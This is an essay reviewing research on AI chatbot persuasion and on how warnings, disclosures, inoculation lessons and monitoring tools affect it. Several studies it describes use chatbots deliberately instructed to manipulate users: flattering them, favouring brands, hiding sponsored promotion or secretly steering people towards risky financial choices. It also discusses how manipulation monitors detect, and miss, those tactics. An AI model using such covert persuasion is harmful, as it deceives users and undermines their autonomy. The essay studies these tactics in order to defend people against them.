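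People who did notice may have had little reason to care. Persuasion knowledge helps people resist when they want to, but it doesn't motivate them to resist. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and people lost nothing by taking the chatbot's advice. Someone who wants a thriller for the weekend may be glad of any suggestion, unlike someone who opposes denser housing and has a view to defend.

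### Announcing that the chatbot will try to change your mind

Studies of conspiracy theories come closer to testing how warnings affect good arguments, because a chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory is usually right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first of their two experiments, a chatbot tried to talk people out of their theory, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, and by 9.1 points when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.

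Several other changes made no clear difference either. Belief fell by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, by 11.6 when they told the chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them, and by 13.8 when they asked it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies.

Telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was the only change that clearly weakened it. Belief then fell by just 3.8 points. This version still told people that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies and stories instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

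In the second experiment, some people talked with a chatbot about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 among people who had the standard conversation, so drift explains little of the effect.

### Whether warnings spare good arguments

To make these results comparable, the table shows how much of the chatbot's effect remained when people saw each kind of notice.

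| Notice | What the chatbot was doing | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about language models, sometimes with the chatbot's side (Orchinik and Rand) | Arguing about housing and other political questions | 52% |
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Promoting a policy | 104% |
| AI label and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Promoting a policy | 50% |
| Briefing and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Promoting books | 86% |
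| Announcement of its aim (Costello and colleagues) | Debunking a conspiracy theory | 83% |

The evidence is too thin to conclude that a warning weakens slanted arguments and leaves sound ones nearly intact. If warnings did this, premise 4 would hold for them, and a paragraph of text would achieve what years of work on games and videos has only partly achieved.

The 83% figure is uncertain because only 132 people heard the announcement. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the chatbot's normal effect. They estimate that the announcement reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 2.5. They calculate that it is at least 97% likely that half or more of the effect remained, but the announcement could easily have removed a quarter or a third of it.

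The comparison with politics is even less certain. The announcement cut the effect of debunking by about 16%, while the general and specific warnings together cut political persuasion by 48%. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the gap is 32 percentage points, give or take about 41, so we can't be confident that there is any difference.

If the difference is real, it may come from what the notices said and not from the quality of the arguments. People in the conspiracy study heard only that the AI would try to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand told people that such systems can manipulate and leave things out, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told them the AI had been instructed to deceive them. An intention to argue is a much weaker reason for distrust than manipulation or deception.

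Persuasion knowledge theory suggests another explanation. A chatbot that tells a moon-landing denier that the landings were real is obviously trying to change that person's mind, so announcing that aim adds very little. If so, the same announcement would do just as little to protect people from a chatbot that openly argued for a false theory.

The studies also differed in their participants, models, questions and countries. People in the conspiracy study began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100, whereas the British study used policies on which chatbots had already proved unusually persuasive.

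The political results are ambiguous for a different reason. Orchinik and Rand note that their questions typically have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides, and their chatbot argued against most participants' existing views. If denser housing really is a good idea, the warning stopped some supporters from changing their minds for the worse, but also stopped some opponents from changing theirs for the better. When persuasion falls by half in both directions, people have become more resistant, but we can't tell whether their judgment has improved.

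Some evidence suggests that the resistance was indiscriminate. In the British study, disclosing the instructions was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies, and Orchinik and Rand found no clear variation among their topics. If warnings led people to examine arguments more carefully, we would expect the chatbot to lose less influence where its case was strong. The pattern fits people discounting whatever the chatbot says, but the evidence is weak because nobody rated the strength of the cases, and the method behind the 60 estimates pulls them towards their average.

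Giving a chatbot's facts less weight can be reasonable, though. A voter who mistakes an advocate for a neutral source gives its facts too much weight, and she should give them less once she knows that somebody selected them, as with the 8 favourable housing studies out of 20. Whether she should give them half as much weight depends on what the chatbot left out, and none of these notices included that information.

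The conspiracy study is somewhat reassuring about warnings that work by reducing trust. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop of about 2 points in conspiracy belief, and even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by more than 10 points compared with a control group. If that relationship is causal, a warning would have to reduce trust a great deal before it stopped a chatbot from correcting people with facts, and the warnings in the political experiments barely reduced trust.

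### Lessons that qualify as inoculation

None of these notices is inoculation, strictly speaking, because none refutes anything in advance. The general warning is a forewarning, and the card with the chatbot's instructions discloses intent. The forewarning comes closest because it names one technique, selective presentation, but it doesn't give an example or explain how to respond. The most impressive results on protecting people from chatbots therefore come from tests of other remedies, and the tests of inoculation itself are much smaller.

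For *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MindFort, a website where a chatbot first takes the wrong side on a subject such as dental hygiene or binge drinking, then leads the user to work out what is wrong with each of several misconceptions. The researchers compared this with reading an essay in support of the truth, with researching and writing refutations, and with no preparation. Each of the 61 participants went through all four conditions, on a different subject each time. After each condition, participants read a persuasive essay that argued against the truth and misused citations.

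On the 15-point scale McGuire used in 1961, the hostile essay lowered certainty by 2.18 points among people with no preparation, 1.80 among those who had read the supportive essay, 1.62 among those who had written refutations, and 0.50 among those who had talked with the chatbot. Szabó and colleagues conclude that the method works, and in a direct comparison the chatbot worked clearly better than no preparation.

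Their other analyses are less encouraging. A test for any difference among the four conditions was not significant. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between subjects, the chatbot's benefit was only 0.32 points, well within the margin of error. When the researchers measured the change from before the lesson instead of after it, certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and by 0.54 with the supportive essay, though no two conditions clearly differed. The study had only 61 people, so it is hard to conclude more than that the idea deserves a larger trial.

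MindFort also uses a chatbot to inoculate people against an essay, but the problem is persuasion by chatbots. People may learn less from talking with a helpful AI than they seem to at the time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that such conversations corrected people's beliefs but did not make them better at spotting misinformation by themselves.

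The best evidence on lessons that people then had to use in a live conversation comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues. They had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media with a chatbot's help. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic: it flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed human memories, slipped in a topic nobody had raised, or encouraged something risky. After each of these replies, people made a choice that showed whether they had followed the chatbot's lead.

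Two of the five groups had a lesson beforehand. One read a briefing on the five tactics, and the other read it and also wrote a manipulative message, much as players do in the game Bad News. Two more had no lesson but got alerts during the conversation.

| Help | Choices that followed the chatbot's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
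| Alerts that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Each lesson lowered the figure by about 12 percentage points, but with only 30 people in a group, either result could be due to chance. If the true benefit is that large, a bigger experiment should easily confirm it and would provide the first solid evidence in this group of studies that inoculation works on conversations with an AI. The writing exercise seems to have added nothing to the briefing.

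### Alerts during the conversation

Alerts that people could dismiss were the only help that clearly worked. They came from a tool called AI Watchdog, which uses a separate language model to check each of the chatbot's replies for the five tactics. When it detects one, a cartoon dog beside the conversation barks, names the tactic and prompts the user to think again. Half of the participants without any help chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible alerts. Requiring users to write an answer before continuing may have made the alerts less effective, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

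It is unclear why the alerts worked. People could mark any message they found manipulative, but 80% of participants never marked one of the manipulative replies. Those who received alerts marked these replies no more often than the rest, and reported no more manipulation afterwards. Some may have judged the chatbot's suggestion more carefully without thinking of it as manipulation, while others may simply have obeyed the alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise this danger, and describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion that somebody with bad motives could use to steer people.

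The alerts also appeared on harmless replies. On average, people with dismissible alerts got about nine on the ten replies that the researchers had scripted as manipulative and about four on the 18 ordinary ones, so nearly a third of the alerts were false alarms. The compliance figures cover only the choices that followed manipulative replies, so we can't tell from them whether false alarms led people to reject good suggestions, which we would need to know for premise 4.

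A second tool had a larger effect. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful view, for example by encouraging risky decisions about money. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, and the hidden aim it might serve.

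People with this help moved 3.3 points towards the harmful view, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. This 78% reduction was larger than any of the warnings achieved. The researchers can't say how much of it came from the tags and explanations and how much from the initial notice, which resembles an ordinary forewarning.

The tool also had access to the tactic the chatbot chose before writing each reply, which no real tool would have. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with human labels only slightly better than chance. The two human labellers agreed with each other only moderately. AI Watchdog's detector did much better, probably because its chatbot's script made each tactic fairly blatant.

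Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so distrust was always the right response. Participants who saw the tags rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less capable, and its advice as less accurate and less helpful. We don't know how they would have treated an honest chatbot that the tool had tagged by mistake. By the end, after the researchers had explained the deception, both groups had less trust in AI assistants in general. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the tags, so protecting people against one chatbot may also change their attitudes to others.

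Most people who saw the tags didn't confront the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 of their messages and found that about 40% carried on with the conversation, 28% disputed the substance of what the chatbot said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who argued about the substance tended to move less towards the harmful view, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place. If arguing does help, a tool could label a reply and also suggest a question to ask, such as what the alternatives are or where a figure comes from.

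### Familiar warnings and dishonest persuaders

Each of these experiments tested its warning in a single session. People get used to warnings, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that theirs may weaken with repetition, as do Smith and colleagues. This problem is probably worst for a general warning that appears on every chatbot. Usually nothing bad will follow it, so users will learn to skip it, as many presumably skip the small print saying chatbots make mistakes. An intent disclosure that appears only when somebody has given the chatbot a side to argue for should stay noticeable for longer. Changing the look of a warning can also slow the decline, according to research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

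Timing raises a similar doubt. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning immediately before the conversation, whereas a lesson at school would come months or years earlier and might be forgotten. The inoculation text on climate change lost about half its effect in eight days.

Intent disclosure also depends on the persuader's honesty. Someone who tells a chatbot to hide its purpose can also leave that purpose out of the disclosure, or describe it as helping people explore an issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which the law would have to enforce. Their results show why a voluntary scheme would probably fail. Disclosure halved the campaign's persuasive effect, made people judge its methods less acceptable, and increased their support for penalties against it. A rival campaign that disclosed nothing would avoid these disadvantages, and might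 even benefit from other campaigns' disclosures if voters came to assume that a chatbot without a notice was neutral.

Advertisers may have different incentives from political campaigns, which might well prefer concealment. Salvi and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to hide that it was promoting certain books. People scored below 10% at naming the promoted books afterwards, but only 40.7% chose one, compared with 55.5% when labels were displayed. The chatbot that sold the most promoted the books strongly, neither hiding nor disclosing the promotion. A bookseller choosing between subtle and labelled promotion would therefore do better with labels.

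General warnings and independent monitors don't need the persuader's cooperation, because a school can give the warning and a user can install the monitor. But a monitor has to read everything the user and the chatbot write, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered such conversations sensitive. They want future versions of their monitor to run entirely on the user's device, which the current one doesn't do. A monitor that only reads the conversation also can't detect what the chatbot has left out, so it would find nothing to flag if the housing chatbot politely and accurately described its 8 favourable studies.

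## Whether it is good to be hard to persuade

A voter who can't tell, even with the tools she has, whether a chatbot is misleading her could refuse to change her mind. According to Premise 4 of the case for inoculation, this resistance is a failure because it blocks sound arguments as well as misleading ones. But some people think refusing is often the right policy. If they are correct, even a lesson that only made people more stubborn might be worth giving.

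### The case for ignoring clever arguments

Scott Alexander defends stubbornness in his 2013 Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning they won't accept a conclusion even after it has been proved to them. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that teaching most people this skill would be a terrible idea.

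When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he read Velikovsky's critics and found them obviously right too, then the replies to the critics, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Each had seemingly unbeatable evidence for a different explanation of Noah's Flood, such as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a tsunami from a meteor. They couldn't all be right, so Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. He now believes what professors of archaeology believe, even when he reads a brilliant argument against them.

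He reasons that an argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions tend to get more persuasive arguments than false ones. We can estimate the strength of this evidence from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% of the time when arguing for false ones. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot is as likely to be arguing for the false answer as for the true one, and then notices that it has convinced her. That fact alone should multiply her odds that it is right by 81/71, or about 1.14, which takes her from 50% to 53%, though she probably feels much surer than that.

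The calculation assumes that she can't judge the argument any other way and that the chatbot is wrong half the time. Neither is true of someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a subject she knows. Alexander also limits his advice. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and gives up on it mainly in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people are in this position much more often than he is, and that they are wise to reject any belief that sounds weird.

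A law student who commented on the essay gives the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Supporters of the policy had legal and scientific arguments that impressed many of the best-educated people in the country. Pierce Butler was the only justice who dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thinks Butler was wrong about everything else, so the case is little evidence that stubbornness is good in general.

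Alexander's example of doctors is more helpful. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then complain that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. The second complaint explains the behaviour in the first. Doctors can reasonably ignore a new study because specialist institutions will compare it with others and tell them what to conclude. But if the voter ignores a chatbot's case for denser housing, no institution will tell her how to weigh lower rents against the character of her street, so she will probably keep the opinion she started with.

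### What stubborn people miss

Being hard to persuade is good only if one's opinions are mostly right. Alexander points out that people who grew up among believers in astrology find the claim that it doesn't work weird. He also admits that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. Everyone else depends on them to find such errors, and then has to be open enough to listen.

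Some philosophers consider any resistance to evidence a defect. Simion's *Resistance to Evidence* treats a mind that doesn't respond to good evidence as malfunctioning, like a lung that doesn't take up oxygen.

Conversations with AI now provide direct evidence that people can benefit from being persuadable. A 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues showed that a short conversation with a chatbot called DebunkBot could substantially and lastingly reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The conversation also reduced their belief in other popular conspiracy theories by about 2.5 points out of 100. These were mostly old theories that people had spent years refuting.

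Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested chatbots on conspiracy theories that were only days old (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy, and another after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. They randomly assigned people to discuss their theory with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to talk them out of it, to debate with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions, or to read a list of 15 facts about the event.

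Compared with the debate about pets, a conversation of about seven minutes reduced belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, while the list of facts reduced it by only about 1 point. So someone willing to read the facts but not to argue would have missed most of the benefit.

This may not all have been a benefit, though. In the days after the attempt on Trump's life, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on reminding people that little was known and advising them to consult credible sources. People should be less confident when they know very little, but the chatbot could have given the same reminders if there had been a real conspiracy. Costello and colleagues hope that a chatbot would fail to debunk a real one, at least where evidence of it exists, but in the first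 week such evidence often doesn't exist yet.

In 34 conversations, the chatbot also wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered, presumably because its training had ended before his death. Any participants who rejected this claim were right.

The researchers also tested whether debunking changed how people reacted to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second incident. After the Kirk experiment, however, the chatbot had no clear effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. They suggest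 that debunking one theory may work as prebunking for the next. If it does, a lesson that made people avoid arguing with chatbots would leave them less protected against misinformation.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their reading of the conversations from 2024 that the people most invested in a conspiracy theory often resisted by treating the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Stubbornness seems to have protected these people from the arguments they most needed to hear. Strong belief doesn't always have this effect, since the people surest of their theories about Kirk's murder changed their views slightly more than the others.

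Wardle and colleagues also worry about people who did change their minds. Some may have deferred to the machine's apparent authority without judging its evidence. They would then hold truer beliefs but be no better prepared for a chatbot that argues for something false.

### Why knowing the answer isn't enough

Perhaps it is reasonable to be stubborn only about things we know. The philosopher Saul Kripke found a puzzle in this idea, which he presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972 and which Gilbert Harman made widely known. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls it the dogmatism paradox and illustrates it with a parked car. The reasoning goes like this:

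1. I know that my car is in the car park.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.

It seems to follow that I can disregard any future evidence that my car is gone. If my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed, I can dismiss his report. I can also dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the empty space where I left the car. This conclusion is absurd, although each step towards it seems reasonable.

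Harman answers that new evidence can change what I know. Before I talked to Doug, I knew where my car was, so I also knew that any evidence to the contrary would be misleading. After hearing his report, I no longer know where my car is, so I no longer know that his report is misleading and have no grounds for ignoring it. Likewise, a voter may know today that a zoning reform failed, but that doesn't entitle her to ignore a better study next year.

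This leaves two gaps. First, Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could act while he still had the knowledge, for instance by making sure he never spoke to Doug. Second, evidence can deserve some attention even when it is too weak to destroy knowledge. If I know a coin is fair, I may still know it after a long run of heads, but it would be dogmatic to ignore the run.

Bob Beddor's reply to the quick-thinking dogmatist relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that if gathering evidence takes no money, time or effort, people can expect to make better decisions by gathering it than by avoiding it. Beddor adds that it is irrational to plan to do something you can foresee will be irrational, so planning to avoid evidence is irrational too.

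However, Good's theorem doesn't refute Alexander, because it assumes that people interpret evidence correctly, which he couldn't do with Velikovsky. It also assumes that getting evidence takes no time or effort, while a conversation about zoning takes time. The theorem does show that distrusting arguments is a remedy for our limitations, not an ideal. Someone who became better at judging the evidence on ancient history would have less reason to ignore it.

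The encyclopedia also describes an auditor who expects a client to show him a biased list of facts and therefore ignores the list. This needn't be dogmatic, because he has independent evidence of the bias and isn't just assuming that whatever contradicts him is misleading. A voter who knows that a chatbot shows only favourable studies is in a similar position, but if she also knows how many studies there are, she can do better than ignore the ones it shows her.

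### How leaders inoculate their followers

People who want to protect a false belief can also warn their audience in advance. In 2015, the American television presenter Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly said the real causes were machines that replaced workers and the high cost of doing business. Viewers who later heard Obama's explanation had already heard O'Reilly dismiss it, although he gave no evidence against it in those remarks.

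*Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) is named for a move in which a speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will meet contrary evidence, while implying that this evidence is misleading or already accounted for. Begby says this can inoculate an audience and open the way to exploitation, which he calls "epistemic grooming". But he also thinks it can be a legitimate way to guide people through evidence they can't assess alone. For example, a doctor might warn a patient that she will find advice online to stop taking her medicine.

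More surprisingly, Begby claims that listeners can rationally accept such a warning. If I have good reason to believe what someone tells me, I also have good reason to trust their assessment of the evidence, which includes the warning. So someone brought up in a cult could reason perfectly well and still dismiss every outsider who tells the truth.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself adds nothing. Suppose a stranger tells you it is two o'clock but warns you that others may say four. You should trust her less than if she had just given you the time, because she has revealed that there is disagreement. A rational listener lowers her confidence when she hears such a warning, so she doesn't need to lower it again when she encounters the disagreement. If a law professor warns you that people in bars will dispute her view of a court decision, you can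 reasonably ignore those people, but you could have done so without the warning because you already trusted her more. Butzer predicts that Begby will object, and says that any such defence will fail.

Thomas Kelly objects that what you ought to believe shouldn't depend on which expert you happen to meet first. Suppose two equally good experts disagree, each is ready to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which you meet first. If warnings had the force Begby describes, the coin would also decide what you ought to believe. Begby agrees that the warning has no force in that case. His best example is a trusted expert who warns you about a stranger whose credentials you don't know and who would otherwise seem credible. Butzer answers that even then you have learned that a credible-looking person disagrees.

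Butzer seems right about bare warnings, but he deliberately sets aside warnings that discredit a source. If the expert tells you the stranger works for a property developer, she gives you new information you can check. The notices that revealed a chatbot's instructions did this too. A real refutation also gives people something to examine, which is the main difference between inoculation and what O'Reilly did. If the refutation is sloppy, or answers an argument nobody serious makes, that difference mostly disappears.

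Repeated warnings can cut people off from outsiders. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two kinds of closed community. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant outside voices, perhaps only because their friends all share their views. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They trust one another greatly, and their shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's main example is the audience of the radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the mainstream media discredited almost every source except himself and a few allies. Nguyen compares this to what cults reportedly do to new members.

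Seeing the missing evidence may free someone from a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because outsiders who argue against the chamber's beliefs are doing what its leaders predicted. Inoculation against AI persuasion could have a similar effect if people learned to treat every persuasive chatbot as a manipulator, since they would then find a good argument suspicious. One general warning is still very different from an echo chamber, though, because it doesn't tell people to trust a particular group instead.

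Not everyone thinks echo chambers are bad. Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that joining one can be a person's best defence in a society full of deliberate deception. In *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, Hales considers them good when they strengthen true beliefs and inoculate members against falsehoods. Carey and Ventham argue in *There is no fresh air* that the usual definitions are so broad that everyone is already in many echo chambers. So the fact that cult leaders do something similar isn't a decisive objection to inoculation. The greater difficulty is that members of good and bad echo chambers have heard much the same things about outsiders, and they can't easily tell which kind they are in.

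### Whether inoculation is itself manipulation

Critics have accused prebunkers of being manipulative themselves. An article in the magazine Salvo says they attack opponents personally and engage in "poisoning the well" before anyone has heard the opposing view. The article introduces this accusation with the words "be forewarned", so it treats prebunkers roughly the way it says they treat their opponents.

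Whether the charge is fair depends on the lesson and on what we mean by manipulation. McGuire disguised his lessons as a test of analytical skill, so he influenced his students covertly until he explained himself at the end. A video that openly teaches viewers to recognise scapegoating isn't covert. A lesson that presented a feeble argument as the best available would be trickery, even if its conclusion were true. And a team that chose its lessons purely by how much resistance they produced would show the indifference to reasons that Klenk considers manipulative. It could avoid this by choosing the lessons that most improved people's judgement.

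Defenders of inoculation can reply that it adds to what people know and leaves them free to listen to anyone. Van der Linden and colleagues prefer it to some other remedies partly because it raises fewer problems for free expression. That is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it doesn't settle who should decide what people learn to resist.

In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi offers a standard for censors that is partly relevant here. Joshi argues that to block future evidence, a censor must be justified in thinking both that it will be weak, misleading or non-existent and that many people would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. The first condition requires more than knowing that the current view is true. For example, a researcher whose large, careful study finds that one thing causes another may be justified in believing the result, but not in dismissing future studies, which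 might reveal a flaw in hers.

Inoculating people against a claim doesn't block it, so the standard should be lower than for blocking it. But the standard should be higher than for stating an opinion, because the inoculator is telling people how to treat evidence they haven't seen and that may not exist yet. McGuire's defence of yearly chest X-rays would have failed this standard, since nobody in 1961 could be sure what later studies would find. A refutation of a rumour that an election has changed date would easily meet it.

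Joshi also describes how evidence can be useful in ways a censor doesn't foresee. A study might fail to support its author's conclusion, but an attentive reader could still learn something else from it that is true. People who have learned to dismiss the study will miss that. Someone refuting the study can reduce this loss by explaining exactly which inference fails, instead of telling people that the source is worthless.

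The choice of which techniques to teach people about isn't neutral, even though teaching techniques avoids taking sides on particular claims. A lesson against appeals to fear burdens people who have something frightening and true to report more than those who want to reassure the public. The sponsor matters too. Google, which helped make the inoculation videos on YouTube, also sells advertising and runs a chatbot, so it may be more willing to teach people about scapegoating than about the ways a chatbot can promote a product.

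Inoculation also raises a question of consent. Joshi quotes a definition of epistemic paternalism as intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent and for the good of their own beliefs. A student who enrols in a course on persuasion has consented, while someone who sees an inoculation video before a music clip has not. Still, a 19-second video doesn't seem like a significant interference, especially when the viewer can scroll past it. Compulsory lessons for every schoolchild would need a better justification, as would a tool that commented on each of a user's conversations.

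### Deciding whom to trust

People can adjust their trust to the source and the message, rather than believing every good argument or ignoring them all. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans already have mental mechanisms for doing this. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If they had no way to filter what they heard, communication might do them more harm than good.

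Hugo Mercier, one of the team, concludes that people are less gullible than we tend to think. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discusses evidence that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers rarely change many people's minds by much. He thinks people are fairly good at working out whom to trust, and that they are too hard to influence rather than too easy. If he is right, training people to resist persuasion in general would make this error worse. His view fits the finding that people already tend to doubt true news more than they should.

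But vigilance relies on cues, and language models may have made some of them useless. A person who can discuss zoning fluently for fifteen minutes, with a relevant figure for every objection, has probably studied it, though that doesn't guarantee they are honest. A model can argue either side just as fluently, and almost instantly. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that the features that make chatbots useful may also allow them to bypass our vigilance, even when nobody intends to deceive us. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental finding.

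Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is more optimistic. He expects that if people fill models with invented facts, others will trust the models less, so misinformation will become less effective. This seems plausible for errors that users discover but less so for others, since people in the study by Jones and colleagues kept following a chatbot that was always wrong unless somebody showed them the correct answers.

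Vigilant people could rely on other cues that are harder to fake, such as whether a chatbot has been right about things they later verified. They could also ask a second chatbot to argue the other side. One from a different company probably doesn't have the same hidden instruction. But Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein about someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes more confident with each one. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than one model's answer.

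### When resistance pays

How hard to persuade someone should be depends on how often the people and chatbots around her try to mislead her. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that misleading and sound attempts at persuasion are equally likely to succeed if nobody prepares her, and that the harm of a misleading success equals the benefit of a sound one. Let *m* be the share of attempts that mislead. If preparation cuts misleading persuasion by a fraction *b* and sound persuasion by a fraction *g*, it does more good than harm when

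*m* × *b* > (1 − *m*) × *g*,

which is the same as *m* > *g* / (*b* + *g*).

If preparation halves both misleading and sound persuasion, it does more good than harm only when more than half of all attempts are misleading. If it halves misleading persuasion but cuts sound persuasion by only 16%, that threshold falls to about 24% (0.16 / (0.50 + 0.16) ≈ 0.24).

These percentages are illustrative because they come from different studies. Halving is close to the 48% cut that Orchinik and Rand found when they warned people about political chatbots, but nobody showed that those chatbots' arguments were misleading. The 16% comes from the conspiracy experiment in which people heard in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. That estimate was so uncertain that the true reduction could be as large as 56%, or there might be none. No experiment has measured both effects with the same warning.

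The next table adds two cases. The first has that larger loss of sound persuasion. In the second, a misleading success does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, so the misleading side of the inequality is multiplied by ten.

| Cut in misleading persuasion | Cut in sound persuasion | Harm compared with benefit | Preparation pays if the share that misleads is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Equal | 50% |
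| 50% | 16% | Equal | 24% |
| 50% | 56% | Equal | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | Ten times as great | 9% |

The last row shows why it can be sensible to hang up on every stranger who calls about an investment. A few may have a good offer, but missing it is a small loss compared with losing one's savings to a fraudster. Alexander's refusal to consider new theories of ancient history is sensible for a different reason, which is that nearly all the exciting ones are wrong.

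Ordinary help from a chatbot is different from both. When Akbulut and colleagues asked a model only to help a simulated user decide, they found manipulative cues in 1.9% of its replies. These cues are a poor measure of how often replies mislead, especially as they don't include paltering. But the true share of misleading replies would have to be more than ten times as high to reach even the 24% threshold. Someone who asks such a chatbot about a rash or a tax form would probably lose more than she gained by halving her willingness to listen. She would have much more reason to doubt it if she knew that somebody had told it to argue for one side.

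## Duties on those who deploy persuasive AI

Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions knows which side it will argue for, while the person talking with it usually has to guess, which is a reason to expect persuaders to act before their audiences do. Premise 5 of the case for inoculation is that the drawbacks of preparing people are acceptable and that no other remedy makes preparation unnecessary. The most obvious other remedy is rules for the companies and campaigns behind persuasive chatbots.

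### Who should do the work

One argument for such rules is that potential victims shouldn't have to defend themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) that some manipulation is a form of theft, and that the law should forbid theft whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. When somebody steals a bicycle, we blame the thief, even if the owner could have bought a better lock. Likewise, it seems wrong to blame a voter misled by a campaign for not having taken a course on resisting manipulation.

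Sunstein offers two grounds for a moral right against manipulation. The first is the Kantian argument that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of control over their own choices. The second is that manipulation tends to reduce people's welfare, because they usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who take over their choices. The welfare argument is weaker for a question like zoning, where a chatbot's operators may well know more about rents than the voter does.

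Teaching voters to resist manipulation would also take far more time than disclosure. An hour's lesson for 50 million voters would take 50 million hours, and most of those voters would never talk with a campaign's chatbot. The campaign could write a sentence disclosing its aim in a few minutes. Still, bicycle owners buy locks even though theft is the thief's fault, and voters may likewise need some preparation even if it's fair to expect campaigns to act first.

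The practical argument is that listeners can't check claims during a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the debaters, an unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in roughly 15 minutes. Looking them all up at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, and the voter still wouldn't know what the model had left out, which its operators could tell her immediately.

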